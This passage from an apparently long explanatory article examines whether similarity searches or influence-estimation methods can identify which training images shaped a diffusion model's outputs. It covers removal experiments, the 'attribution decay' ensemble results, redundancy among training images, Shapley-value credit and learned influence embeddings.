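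The class with the highest average CLIP similarity to the image was the most influential one 66.2% of the time. GUDA, which approximates retraining without each class by unlearning that class, identified the most influential class 72.7% of the time. The rate was 60.9% for D-TRAK and 11.8% for TRAK, barely above the 10% expected by chance. CLIP took less than a minute for all the images, GUDA took about two hours, and retraining took more than 200 hours.

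The second experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles. The researchers left out each of 16 styles in turn and tested 320 images, using prompts that described a style without naming it. CLIP similarity identified the most influential style 33.8% of the time and GUDA 45.6%, compared with about 6% by chance.

CLIP was more competitive when the researchers scored the top three groups together, with extra credit for getting the highest positions right. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CLIP scored 0.65 to GUDA's 0.68 for the classes, and 0.67 to GUDA's 0.73 for the styles. A CLIP search is therefore fairly good at producing a shortlist of influential groups but less reliable at picking the most influential one, which is a problem for a payment scheme that gives most of the money to whoever ranks first.

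Wang and colleagues' original unlearning method identified the top style only 4.7% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Its designers meant it to rank individual images, and the researchers gave it only 20 of the 400 images in each style to save time. Still, similarity again beat a method that examines the generator.

The style experiment measures only the influence of the fine-tuning images. Every model started from the same version of Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a huge number of pictures, including art. Leaving cubism out of the fine-tuning removes 400 cubist images, but the model keeps whatever it had already learned about cubism.

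The class experiment's results also depend on how the likelihoods are calculated. When the researchers calculated them more directly for the same retrained models, the two methods agreed on the most influential class for only 68.3% of the images. CLIP's 66.2% is therefore close to the agreement between two ways of measuring the same removals. GUDA's lead may partly reflect its use of the same likelihood estimate as the original test, although it stayed ahead of CLIP under the more direct calculation, by 64.5% to 58.8%.

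### The best result for similarity

The flow-matching experiment by Briq and colleagues gives the strongest support for similarity. They left out one of 12 clusters of celebrity photographs at a time, generated 512 faces, and tested how often each method identified the cluster whose removal changed a face the most. They first used one retrained model per cluster, then averaged the effects over five models with different training seeds.

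| Method | One training seed | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Gradient similarity | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| CLIP similarity | 27.9% | 42.9% |
| Softmax weights | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| DINOv2 similarity | 32.2% | 51.6% |

The similarity scores here compare a face with the average embedding of each cluster. Briq and colleagues' own softmax method follows the generator's path from noise to face and adds up the weight each cluster would have in the ideal formula. DINOv2 beat it without using any information about that path.

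DINOv2 also did well when it missed the top cluster. Leaving out the cluster it chose moved a face by 0.68 on average, nearly three quarters of the way from the result for a random cluster (0.58) to the best possible result (0.72).

The researchers tested whether the set-up had favoured DINOv2, because they had used its embeddings to form the clusters and the generator also worked with DINOv2's representation of images. In a smaller test on 128 faces, with a generator that used a different representation, DINOv2 similarity still came first, at 34.4% against 28.1% for CLIP. When they formed new clusters with CLIP and retrained with one seed, DINOv2 still beat CLIP, by 18.2% to 15.2%, but both did much worse than on the original clusters. So DINOv2's lead wasn't just a result of the set-up, but the success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had grouped the photographs.

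Clusters of similar images may also suit similarity searches in general. Removing a whole cluster removes most of a face's close look-alikes, so the model has few left from which to learn the same features. Searches for individual images lack this advantage. The five-seed results weakly support this explanation, since CLIP did worse using the cluster that contained the single most similar photograph (36.5%) than using cluster averages (42.9%). But the two approaches tied in the single-seed test, and the order reversed with the CLIP clusters.

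The only established gradient method in this test was gradient similarity. Briq and colleagues didn't test D-TRAK or AbU+, which had beaten similarity on MS COCO, so their results also don't show that similarity beats influence estimation in general.

### When retraining gives different answers

All these comparisons treat retraining as the ground truth and score the other methods against it. The flow-matching experiment shows that this standard can be unreliable. Models that differed only in their training seeds agreed on the most influential cluster just 25% of the time, and Briq and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.15 between the models' full rankings of the 12 clusters.

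DINOv2 similarity matched the result of a single retraining run 32.2% of the time, more often than a second retraining run did. This can happen because each run's ranking reflects both the effect of removing the photographs and random variation in training, which differs between runs. DINOv2's ranking doesn't include that random variation. Its errors come from differences between how closely a photograph resembles the generated image and how much it influenced that image.

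Suppose that removing cluster A moves a face by 0.70 on average over many runs, and removing cluster B moves it by 0.67. If chance can add or subtract 0.05 in any one run, B will often appear to have the larger effect. With 12 clusters, several may be close enough to the top to rank first by chance.

Averaging reduces this problem, which is probably why nearly every method's success rate rose by at least eight percentage points with five seeds. The methods' predictions had not changed, so much of their apparent failure was noise in the answers used to score them.

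Five runs aren't enough to remove the noise. A standard formula for the reliability of averages, known as Spearman–Brown, gives a rough idea of how much is left. If single runs have a correlation of r, averages of k runs should have a correlation of:

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.15 and k = 5, this is 0.75/1.6, or about 0.47. A second set of five runs would probably produce a noticeably different ranking, so even a perfect method would sometimes disagree with the five-seed average. DINOv2's 51.6% may therefore understate how often it finds the cluster with the largest average effect.

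The average describes what the training procedure tends to do without a cluster, but a photographer usually wants to know about one particular generator, which a company trained once. Reusing the original training seed wouldn't isolate the effect of what the removed images contained, because removing them also changes which of the remaining images the model trains on together and in what order.

The seeds agreed three times as often as chance would predict, so the clusters did have different effects. But for many of these faces, the top clusters may be too close in influence for any method to rank reliably. Faces are especially difficult because CelebA-HQ, the collection in this experiment, isn't very diverse and its clusters have a lot in common. Horses and lorries are easier to tell apart, so the seeds might agree more often on the classes in CIFAR-10. *GUDA* trained only one model without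 each class, so its results can't confirm this.

The MS COCO comparison is less vulnerable to this problem. Chance affected each retrained model there too, but the researchers compared the results with random removals and averaged them over 110 images, which largely cancels out the effects of chance. It is therefore much safer to say that AbU+ is generally better than CLIP at finding influential photographs than to say that it found the right ones for a particular image.

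### Large removals and small models

Each of these experiments removed many images at once. The smallest removal, 500 photographs from MS COCO, was 0.4% of the training set. The same share of Stable Diffusion's 2.3 billion images would be nearly ten million. Briq and colleagues removed about 8% of their photographs at a time, *GUDA* removed 10% in its class experiment, and Zhao and colleagues removed 20%. The results show that similar images matter when a large number of them are removed together, but not that the first image in a list of search results made a difference.

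The generators were also small, apart from the Stable Diffusion model in the style experiment, which the researchers only fine-tuned. The CIFAR-10 models generate images 32 pixels wide. The MS COCO model had a smaller denoising network than Stable Diffusion 2 and was trained on a tiny fraction of the data. Wang and colleagues also applied AbU+ to Stable Diffusion, but retraining that model repeatedly would have taken too much computation, so they couldn't check the method's rankings by removing the images.

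Within these limits, images or groups that a good encoder scored as similar to an output usually influenced it more than random ones did, and sometimes more than those chosen by an influence estimator. But similarity was an incomplete guide to influence. On MS COCO, even the images chosen with DINO had little more than half to two thirds of the effect of those chosen with AbU+, and in the experiment that favoured similarity most, DINOv2 still missed the top cluster for almost half of the faces.

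## Why removing the closest match often changes nothing

The removal experiments took out hundreds or thousands of images together, but a photographer whose picture tops the search results wants to know the effect of that one picture. Removing it alone usually changes the generated image much less, because the generator can learn the same things from other training images.

The ideal denoiser, which averages all the training images according to how well they fit the noisy picture, shows how strong this effect can be. With training points at 0, 1 and 4, a noisy input of 0.8 and a noise level of σ = 1, removing the point at 1 shifts the answer by 0.55. Adding copies of that point changes the result:

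| Copies of the point at 1 | Shift from removing one copy | Shift from removing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.90 |

Every copy is equally close to the input, so a search would rank them all first. With ten copies, removing any one hardly changes the answer, but removing all ten moves it from 0.93 to 0.03.

The copies don't have to be exact. If the training set contains a point at 0.9 instead of a second point at 1, removing the point at 1 shifts the answer by 0.17, almost as little as with an exact duplicate. Similarly, removing one of several photographs of the Eiffel Tower taken from the same lawn could change little, even if no two were identical.

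### Two training sets with no images in common

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested redundancy by replacing the whole training set. They shrank photographs of celebrities' faces to 80 × 80 pixels, filtered out near-duplicates, and drew two sets with no images in common. They then trained a network on each set and generated faces from both, using the same starting noise.

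With up to 100 images per set, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled particular training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the images in either set. Two networks each trained on 20,000 small photographs of bedrooms also produced images much more like each other than like the closest training image.

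If a search of the first training set finds a face much like the one both networks generated, that photograph still can't be necessary for generating the face, however good the match is. The second network generated it without training on any image in the first set.

The training images still had an effect. Each network learned from 100,000 faces, and a network trained on bedrooms would have produced different images. The filter targeted near-identical pictures, so different photographs of the same person could have ended up in both sets. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of one photograph than about the effect of all the photographs of one person.

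The networks didn't agree perfectly either. In one example, they started from the same noise and followed similar paths for about half of the denoising process, then split and produced different faces. Near such a split, a small difference in the training data might be enough to change the final image.

### A generator with parts that can be switched off

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, wanted to test the effect of removing each training image individually. To avoid retraining for each image, they designed a diffusion ensemble, a generator that can drop any image after training.

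The ensemble consists of several diffusion models that train separately. At each denoising step, they all predict the noise and the program averages their predictions. Each model trains on a different selection of images. With four models and six images, the plan could look like this:

| Training image | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | | |
| B | yes | | yes | |
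| C | yes | | | yes |
| D | | yes | yes | |
| E | | yes | | yes |
| F | | | yes | yes |

To remove image A, the program switches off models 1 and 2, then uses models 3 and 4 to generate the picture again from the same noise and prompt. Neither was trained on A, but each of the other five images was used to train at least one of them. Because each image has a different pair of models, the program can remove any of the six in the same way.

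A modest number of models can cover a very large training set. Most of the ensembles in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, the 2024 preprint of this research, had 22 models, each trained on about half of the data. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 models out of 22, so each of 50,000 images can easily be assigned to a different combination.

Gifford told MIT that this was the first exact method for deleting data efficiently on a large scale. It is exact in the sense that the remaining models never trained on the deleted image. But they don't represent the remaining data evenly. In the table, after removing A, both remaining models have trained on F, while only one has trained on each of the other images, so F gains influence. An earlier paper, *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Dai and Gifford, 2023), proved that avoiding this imbalance would require at least as many models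 as images, which would defeat the purpose.

A removed image could also still influence the output if another part of the generator was trained on it. The preprint's art ensembles worked on pictures compressed by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and according to the preprint, that autoencoder's training data may have overlapped with the ensembles' data. For some of the face ensembles, the researchers avoided this problem by training a simple autoencoder on separate photographs.

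### How the counterfactual radius shrinks

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford removed one unit of training data at a time and measured how much the picture changed. They call the largest change the counterfactual radius. If the radius is small, no single removal changed the picture much.

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, clothing, faces and art. They calculated the radius for 25 to 100 outputs from each ensemble. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law, so each tenfold increase in images divided the radius by about the same factor. The fit was good when they measured distance in pixels (R² = 0.85) and looser with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP (R² = 0.59). They named this trend attribution decay.

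This result is more convincing because larger training sets involved more removals. The radius is the largest of all the changes, so testing more units would tend to increase it by chance, yet it shrank as the training set grew.

A unit was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, all the photographs of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. The radius fell for all three kinds of unit. So even removing an artist's entire contribution mattered less when the generator was trained on more artists' work.

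The radius is smaller for larger training sets, and not only because one unit makes up a smaller share of the data. The researchers divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 random units, so that each removal took out about 1% of the data, or about three images from a set of 256 and 85 from a set of 8,192. The radius was still smaller for the larger set. It also fell in ensembles that followed text prompts, and in ensembles that saw each image the same number of times during training.

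Some outputs did not depend on any single unit. With ordinary pixel values, a radius of exactly zero is practically impossible because tiny fluctuations always leave some difference, so the researchers trained an ensemble on digits in pure black and white. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed the same in every pixel whichever unit the researchers removed.

According to the preprint, these units were 190 random groups of about 316 images each, so the 14 digits stayed the same even when far more than a single image was removed. But each removal switched off only two of the ensemble's 20 models, compared with about half in the main experiments, which probably made a digit less likely to change. Even so, more than 99% of the digits changed by at least one pixel for some removal.

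### Does the ensemble hide the effect of an image?

An ensemble's design could make single training images look more or less important than they would be in an ordinary generator.

Using an ensemble could make individual training images look less important, because only about half of its models are trained on any given image. Averaging their predictions with those of the other models dilutes what they learned from it. A single network trained on all the images might depend more on each one.

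But removing an image also switches off about half of the ensemble, which could change the output even if the image had no influence. In a test from their 2023 paper, Dai and Gifford removed whole classes of digits from an ensemble of seven models, which left four models. Removing the class that a generated digit belonged to turned it into a different digit 93% of the time. Removing some other class also changed the digit 43% of the time, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from shrinking the ensemble.

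The disjoint training sets suggest how these effects change with scale. If networks trained on different sets of 100,000 faces make nearly the same predictions, it hardly matters which members of an ensemble the program switches off. The radius would then be small because the models had learned much the same thing, so the redundancy would be real rather than an artefact of the averaging.

To check their results without ensembles, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits. Two used full training sets of 256 and 1,024 images, and each of the others left out one image. The radius was again smaller for the larger set, so it shrinks with both methods, but the check covered only very small training sets. Paul Melcher, who has worked in image licensing for more than 20 years, goes further than this result when he writes in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back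 to their sources* that the check confirmed that switching off parts of an ensemble gives the same answer as retraining.

The preprint compared the two methods more closely, using training sets of 384 images. For each of 1,024 outputs, the researchers listed the eight training images that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 outputs when the researchers measured influence by switching off parts of an ensemble, and for 283 when they retrained. Chance would have produced about 159. The two methods therefore gave similar rates of overlap between resemblance and influence, but even in these tiny training sets, the lists had nothing in common for more than 70% of the outputs.

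### How often the closest match is wrong

A small radius implies that removing the closest match can't change the picture much. Dai and Gifford also took the training image closest to an output, switched off the models that had trained on it, and generated the picture again. They then searched again with the removed image still in the index. If the new picture had the same closest match, training on that image couldn't have been the reason for the match.

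Some matches may also change because switching off part of an ensemble alters the generated image slightly. If two training images are almost equally close to it, a slight alteration can change which one is closer.

To allow for this, Dai and Gifford also removed random units that the search had not named. They defined the false attribution rate as:

false attribution rate = p₁/p₂

Here p₁ is the proportion of matches that stay the same after removing the named unit, and p₂ is the proportion after removing a random one.

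For example, suppose the match stays the same in 60 of 100 cases after removing the named image, and in 80 of 100 cases after removing a random image. The random removals show that unrelated changes alter about 20% of matches, so the match would stay the same for only about 80% of false attributions. Since it stayed the same in 60 cases, probably about 75 of the 100 attributions were false, a rate of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

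The false attribution rate was generally higher for ensembles trained on more images. The clearest evidence comes from two long series of ensembles, one trained on digits and one on pictures of clothing, with 1,024 outputs from each ensemble. In both series the rate rose almost without interruption as the training set grew, but at different speeds. A rate measured on one kind of image therefore shouldn't be applied to another.

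In one of the paper's examples, an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When the researchers removed everything by Campin, the picture changed significantly. In another example, an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture whose closest match was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. When the researchers removed everything by Jones, the picture stayed largely the same.

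A viewer comparing each output with its closest match could not have known that only one of the matches mattered. But these are only two pictures from different collections, so the number of training images may not be the only reason for the difference.

The formula for the false attribution rate assumes that unrelated changes are equally likely to upset true and false attributions. This might not be true. Suppose that half of the outputs have one clear match that unrelated changes never upset, while the others have several near-ties and keep the same match only 60% of the time. Then p₂ is 0.80. If half of all the attributions are false, the true rate is 0.50, but the formula's answer depends on where the false ones are:

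| Where the false attributions are | p₁ | Estimated rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All among the clear matches | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| All among the near-ties | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Spread evenly | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An error of this kind could make any single rate too high or too low. It is a less plausible explanation for a steady rise across dozens of ensembles, unless the relationship between near-ties and false attributions also changed steadily with size.

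The test can also count an attribution as false when the image had some influence. Removing a photograph of a brown dog might make a generated dog slightly paler, which means the photograph made a difference. But if the paler dog still looks more like that photograph than like any other, the test counts the attribution as false. A false attribution rate of 0.75 therefore means that about 75% of the matches would have been the same with the named image removed, though some of those images may still have affected the output.

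The preprint looked at the size of the effect instead. For each output, the researchers ranked all the units by how much removing each one changed the picture, then checked where the closest match ranked. It tended to rank high in small training sets, but its rank became closer to random as the sets grew. In one set of 8,192 digits, the search found training images that were very close to the outputs, but removing them made no perceptible difference. When all the effects are this small, the order may depend mostly on differences between the remaining parts of the ensemble, so the closest match could still have a slight effect that the ranking doesn't reveal.

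### From 162,770 images to billions

Stable Diffusion was trained on about 14,000 times as many images as the largest of these ensembles. The preprint extended the power law to 100 million images and predicted a radius too small for people to notice. If the law holds at that scale, removing one image from a commercial generator's training set will usually make no visible difference.

However, the radius could be tiny on average but large for some prompts. The effect of removing an image depends on how many others can stand in for it, which varies by subject. A training set of two billion images may have a million photographs of dogs but only one of a rare beetle. If a user asks for that beetle by name, the generator may depend heavily on that one photograph. The ensembles that generated images from prompts were trained only on celebrities' faces, where most features appear in many photographs,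 so they didn't test a case like this.

Dai and Gifford acknowledge that their findings describe typical behaviour and that a generator with a huge training set can still produce an attributable image, such as a near-copy. They suggest that attribution decays because the features that matter are repeated across the training set. If so, they say, removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute.

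Removing duplicates as well as the closest match may help when the duplicates are exact copies, but an experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggests that the benefit may be limited. They removed near-duplicates and trained two networks on disjoint sets of faces, and the networks still learned to draw nearly the same faces. More general redundancy remained, since thousands of different faces can teach a network where to place the eyes.

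### When several causes are each enough

The paper cites the philosopher David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) for its test of influence. Lewis analyses causes in terms of what would have happened without them.

A familiar objection to this kind of test is that it misses causes when an event has more of them than it needs. Suppose a committee of nine passes a motion by seven votes to two. If any one supporter had voted against it, the motion would still have passed by six to three. The test therefore finds that no supporter's vote made a difference, even though the motion passed because of those votes.

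Similarly, removing any one of the ten copies of the point at 1 shifts the answer by only 0.007, but together the copies determine nearly all of it. *Integrated Influence* (2025), a paper on attribution for predictive models, describes each training example as contributing some information that is unique to it and some that it shares with other examples. Removing an example takes away only the unique part, because the others still supply the rest.

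A training image can contribute to an output that survives the image's removal, just as a supporter's vote in the committee example can be unnecessary and still be one of the votes that passed the motion. Some of the public discussion has missed this, treating "no single image was necessary" as if it meant "the images had no effect". Dai was fairly careful, telling MIT that if the output survives every removal, it doesn't make much sense to attribute it to any one piece of data. Gifford went further and raised the possibility of outputs that "have nothing to do with any individual piece of training data", but that doesn't follow from the output surviving every removal.

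Dai and Gifford say their result concerns single units of training data and doesn't rule out attribution to larger groups or approximate attribution. They point out that one could treat the entire training set as a single unit, and attributing every output to it would always be correct. Their tests suggest that individual people and artists are too small to serve as units in large training sets, but the tests leave open whether a larger grouping would work and still be useful.

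Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gives the example of a generator whose output might still resemble a Picasso after all of Picasso's work had been removed from the training data. Melcher argues that, in examples like this, deleting a file doesn't remove the work from the training data, because a large collection also contains reproductions, crops and descriptions of it. A generator that can draw a recognisable version of a famous painting must have got the information from somewhere in its training data.

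Yavuz (2026), in *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked Dai about removing David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* from the training data. Dai called the scenario speculative, but said that a generator might still produce something like the painting if traces of it remained in the data, such as parodies or glimpses of it in other pictures. In that case, the removal would show that the output didn't need the file of the painting itself, but the output would still depend on Hockney's painting through other people's images of it.

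### Removing groups, or averaging over them

One response to the objection is to remove the redundant images together. If removing ten photographs at once changes an output that stayed the same when each was removed separately, the ten mattered as a group.

It's hard to choose which images to remove as a group, and the preprint lists the lack of combined removals among its limitations. Substitutes remain if the group is too small, but removing a large enough group will always change the output. Dai told Yavuz that the model obviously wouldn't exist if someone removed every piece of artwork from the dataset, which is true but doesn't help divide credit among the artists.

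Another response comes from cooperative game theory, which has a standard method for dividing a joint result among the players, called the Shapley value. Applied to training data, it imagines adding the images one at a time in a random order and noting how much the result changes when each image arrives. An image's credit is its average change over all the possible orders:

credit(i) = average of [result with i and the images before it − result with only the images before it]

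In the example with two copies of the point at 1, the points at 0 and 4 always stay in the training set. The first copy added shifts the answer by 0.55, and the second shifts it by only 0.15. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each is credited with the average shift, 0.35.

| Method | Credit for each copy | Total for both | Actual effect of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one copy from the full set | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
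| Add one copy to a set without either | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.70 |
| Average over both orders | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Adding up the effects of single removals gives too little credit. Summing the effects of adding each image alone can give too much, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains. Two near-duplicates may each look very influential alone, but adding both has about the same effect as adding one, so the sum counts their overlap twice. The Shapley average avoids both errors because its credits always add up to the effect of the whole group.

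It also gives identical images equal credit without reducing that credit to almost nothing. With ten copies of the point at 1, each would get 0.09, about 13 times the effect of removing that one copy. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same argument about teams of AI agents. If every agent has an identical clone, removing one agent changes nothing because its clone can do the same work, but a reasonable division of credit would give the two equal shares.

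Shapley averaging also has serious problems, starting with the amount of computation. The smaller of the art ensembles described above had 744 artists, and the number of subsets of those artists has 224 digits. Researchers would therefore have to estimate the average from a small sample of subsets, training or simulating a model for each one.

The average also includes models that nobody would use, because it gives equal weight to every size of subset, from an empty training set to a nearly full one. Generators trained on a hundred images or fewer tend to copy them, as the experiment with faces showed, so adding an image to such a small set could have an enormous effect. Much of an image's credit might come from its effect on these generators, and hardly any from its effect on the real one.

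Credit also depends on whether the method counts files or photographers. If two photographers contribute identical pictures, each gets half the credit. If one of them uploads a second copy and the method counts files, that photographer's share rises to two thirds. Counting photographers would prevent this, but someone would have to know who took each picture.

A Shapley value and a removal test measure different things. A Shapley value can give a photographer credit for a picture even if the output would have looked the same without it. That may be a fair way to divide a payment among people whose pictures had the same effect on the generator, but it would be misleading as evidence that the output depended on any one of those pictures.

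### Why removing hundreds of images still has an effect

Redundancy also explains why these results are consistent with the experiments that removed more images. Wang and colleagues made a generator much worse at reproducing particular pictures by removing 500 well-chosen photographs, or 0.4% of its training set. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* defines influence by the removal of a single image, but its retraining tests remove groups of images. Removing the groups its methods choose visibly changes the regenerated images, while removing random groups barely changes them.

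Dai and Gifford say that most attribution methods look successful because researchers test them by removing large amounts of influential data rather than one image at a time.

The size of the removal can't be the whole explanation, though, because when Serrà and colleagues removed a random 40% of a training set, the generated pictures changed little. A random removal leaves substitutes for nearly everything it takes out. If a training set has 100 photographs of red buses, removing a random 40% of the set leaves about 60 of them, enough for the generator to learn what a red bus looks like. A method that finds and removes 90 of the 100 takes out far fewer images in total but leaves the generator only 10 red buses to learn from.

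The same reasoning applies to the artists. Removing all of Thomas Jones's work selects pictures by painter rather than by resemblance, so other painters' hills, skies and Italian towns remain in the training set. To find out whether the generated landscape depended on paintings like *View of Castel Gandolfo*, one would have to remove similar landscapes by other painters too. If the picture then changed, that would show it depended on a kind of painting Jones contributed to, but not that it depended on Jones.

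## Embeddings trained to predict influence

A nearest-neighbour search returns the images whose embeddings are closest to that of the query image. CLIP was trained to place images near their captions, so a CLIP search finds images with similar subject matter. An embedding trained to place each generated image near the training images that influenced it would let the same kind of search find those images. Examples for training such an embedding are hard to find, because nobody has a list of the images that influenced an ordinary generated image.

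### Adding an image with a known influence

In 2023, Wang and colleagues solved this by adding an influence themselves, which they called attribution by customization. They fine-tuned a pretrained copy of Stable Diffusion on one more image, the exemplar. For a photograph of a particular cat, the caption was "V cat", where V stands for a special word that the model learned to associate with that cat. They then asked the model for pictures of the V cat grooming itself, or for a watercolour of the V cat.

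The fine-tuned model differed from the original only in having trained on the exemplar, so the exemplar must have influenced its pictures. This reverses the counterfactual test by adding an image instead of removing one. Adding an exemplar took about six minutes, so the researchers were able to make more than 18,000 models and four million pictures. About 7,000 of the models learned an object from one photograph, and the rest learned an artistic style from a few images.

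They used these pairs to train a simple layer on top of encoders such as CLIP and DINO. As in CLIP's own training, the loss pulled each generated picture towards its exemplar and pushed it away from wrong answers, which were exemplars from other models. If the wrong answers had come from Stable Diffusion's training set, the layer could have learned to recognise which collection an image came from. The trained embeddings were generally better at finding the exemplar among a million other images, even for kinds of object and sources of artwork absent from the training pairs.

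The benchmark's known answers are incomplete. Stable Diffusion learned about fur and watercolours from its original training images, so they also influenced the pictures, but the benchmark counts them as wrong answers. Fine-tuning also gives the exemplar far more influence than one image among billions would normally have. And since the prompts ask for the exemplar's subject or style, the exemplar nearly always resembles the output in some way. The embedding therefore learns to recognise the same cat in a new pose or medium, but it gets few, if any, examples of an image influencing an output that looks unlike it.

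Wang and colleagues tested how far the approach transfers by fine-tuning models on sets of unrelated photographs from MS COCO. Embeddings that did well on the benchmark also tended to do well on sets of 10 or 100 photographs, but the relationship was weaker for sets of 1,000.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran a removal test on a generator trained in the ordinary way. Removing the 500 photographs ranked highest by CLIP raised the loss on the output by 4.18 thousandths when CLIP had not had customization training and by 4.35 when it had. For DINO, the increases were 4.76 and 4.75. The standard errors were about 0.15, so learning to find exemplars had made little or no difference to finding influential photographs.

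### Learning an influence ranking

The 2025 paper took its examples from an ordinary generator instead. It used AbU+, the slow unlearning method, as a teacher for a fast embedding:

1. Generate 5,000 images from MS COCO captions, using a generator trained on MS COCO.
2. For each generated image, use DINO to find the 10,000 most similar training photographs, and score them with AbU+.
3. Sort the photographs by score and divide each position by 10,000, so the most influential gets 0.0001 and the least influential gets 1.
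4. Train a small network to predict these ranks. Its input is an image's DINO embedding joined to the CLIP embedding of its caption or prompt, and its output is a new embedding of 768 numbers.
5. Run every training photograph through the network once, store the new embeddings, and search them by cosine similarity as usual.

In step 4, the network produces an embedding for the generated image and another for the training photograph. A formula turns their cosine similarity, c, into a predicted rank:

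predicted rank = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × c + b)))

Training adjusts a and b along with the network. If a = −10 and b = 5, a similarity of 0.9 gives a predicted rank of 0.018, or about 180th out of 10,000. A similarity of 0.5 gives a predicted rank of 0.5, or 5,000th. If a photograph with a similarity of 0.9 actually ranked 5,000th, training would move the two embeddings apart. The prediction depends only on cosine similarity, so the finished embeddings work with an ordinary search index.

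One time in ten, the program replaced the candidate with a random photograph from outside the 10,000 and gave it the worst rank. This slightly improved the network's agreement with AbU+, because the network would otherwise not have been trained to rank unrelated photographs.

Wang and colleagues ran the same removal test on the embedding as on the other methods. The table gives the average rise in loss, in thousandths.

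| How the photographs were chosen | 500 removed | 4,000 removed | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.51 | 3.47 | – |
| DINO and CLIP text, before training | 4.88 | 8.02 | 18.6 milliseconds |
| DINO and CLIP text, after training | 5.28 | 9.35 | 18.7 milliseconds |
| AbU+ | 5.83 | 10.70 | 2.28 hours |

With the random baseline subtracted, removing the 500 training images found by the search had 59% of the effect of removing the 500 found by AbU+ before training, and 76% after. When 4,000 images were removed, training raised the figure from 63% to 81%. The search was also about 440,000 times faster than AbU+. Collecting the training examples took 1,250 GPU hours, about as long as running AbU+ on 550 images, so the approach saves time only if people make many queries.

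The improvement was less clear when the researchers generated each picture again and compared the pixels. For 500 removals, the average change rose from 4.63 to 4.78 hundredths, a difference less than the standard error of about 0.2. The evidence that training helped is therefore strongest for the loss, which is also what AbU+ uses to score photographs.

### What a ranking leaves out

The network learns the order of the scores but not their sizes or signs. Suppose AbU+ gave four training images these scores for two different outputs:

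| Training image | Score for a teapot | Score for a dog | Rank for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.32 | 2 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.31 | 3 |
| D | −0.40 | 0.30 | 4 |

For the teapot, A has most of the positive influence and D has negative influence. For the dog, all four images help about equally. The images rank in the same order for both pictures, so a payment scheme based on rank would divide the money the same way. Wang and colleagues tried training the network to predict the scores instead of the ranks, but its agreement with AbU+'s ranking fell from 0.724 to 0.009, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

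The network also learns AbU+'s mistakes. If unlearning exaggerates the influence of a certain kind of photograph, the network will tend to rank that kind too highly, and training it on more examples from the same teacher won't correct this. A more accurate teacher could produce a better embedding, but the examples would need new scores.

Another limitation is that DINO chooses the candidates. For each generated image, AbU+ scored only the 8% of the training set that looked most like it, so an influential photograph that looked quite different would usually go unscored. If the program drew that photograph as one of the random extras, the network would learn to rank it last.

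To test what this shortcut misses, the researchers ran AbU+ on only DINO's 10,000 candidates and repeated the removal test. Removing 500 or 1,000 photographs raised the loss by the same amount as before, but removing 4,000 raised it by 9.7 rather than about 11. Similarity therefore seems good enough to shortlist the photographs that affect this generator most, but it misses some with weaker effects that add up.

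These results also help explain the trained embedding's limitations. With 4,000 removals, its score of 9.35 was already close to the 9.7 that AbU+ achieved with the same shortlist, so improving the network might help little without a better way to choose candidates. With 500 removals, the shortlist did not reduce performance, so the gap probably arose because the network did not match AbU+ exactly.

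The embedding is also specific to the generator its training examples came from. Like any embedding search, it would return the same results for an identical picture and prompt from a different generator, even though that generator might depend on different photographs.

### Applying the method to Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues also trained an embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took 5,000 images that people had made with Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to find the 100,000 nearest matches to each among 400 million captioned images. They then used AbU+ to score a random fifth of those matches. Scoring took about 15,000 GPU hours, even though the 100,000 matches for each image made up only 0.025% of the collection.

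Repeatedly retraining Stable Diffusion would have cost too much, so the researchers tested only whether the embedding ranked candidates for new images in the same order as AbU+. Training improved this agreement, but a search can agree better with AbU+ and still find images with less influence. On MS COCO, an untrained caption search agreed with AbU+ better than a DINO search did, yet removing the 500 photographs with the most similar captions had only a quarter of the effect of removing DINO's top 500, after subtracting the random baseline.

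For Stable Diffusion, the embedding needed text features to predict AbU+'s rankings well. Embeddings that used only images did much worse, even after training. AbU+'s top results often matched the prompt more closely than they matched the generated image. For a prompt that mentioned magical owls, it ranked images of owls highly although the generated image contained none.

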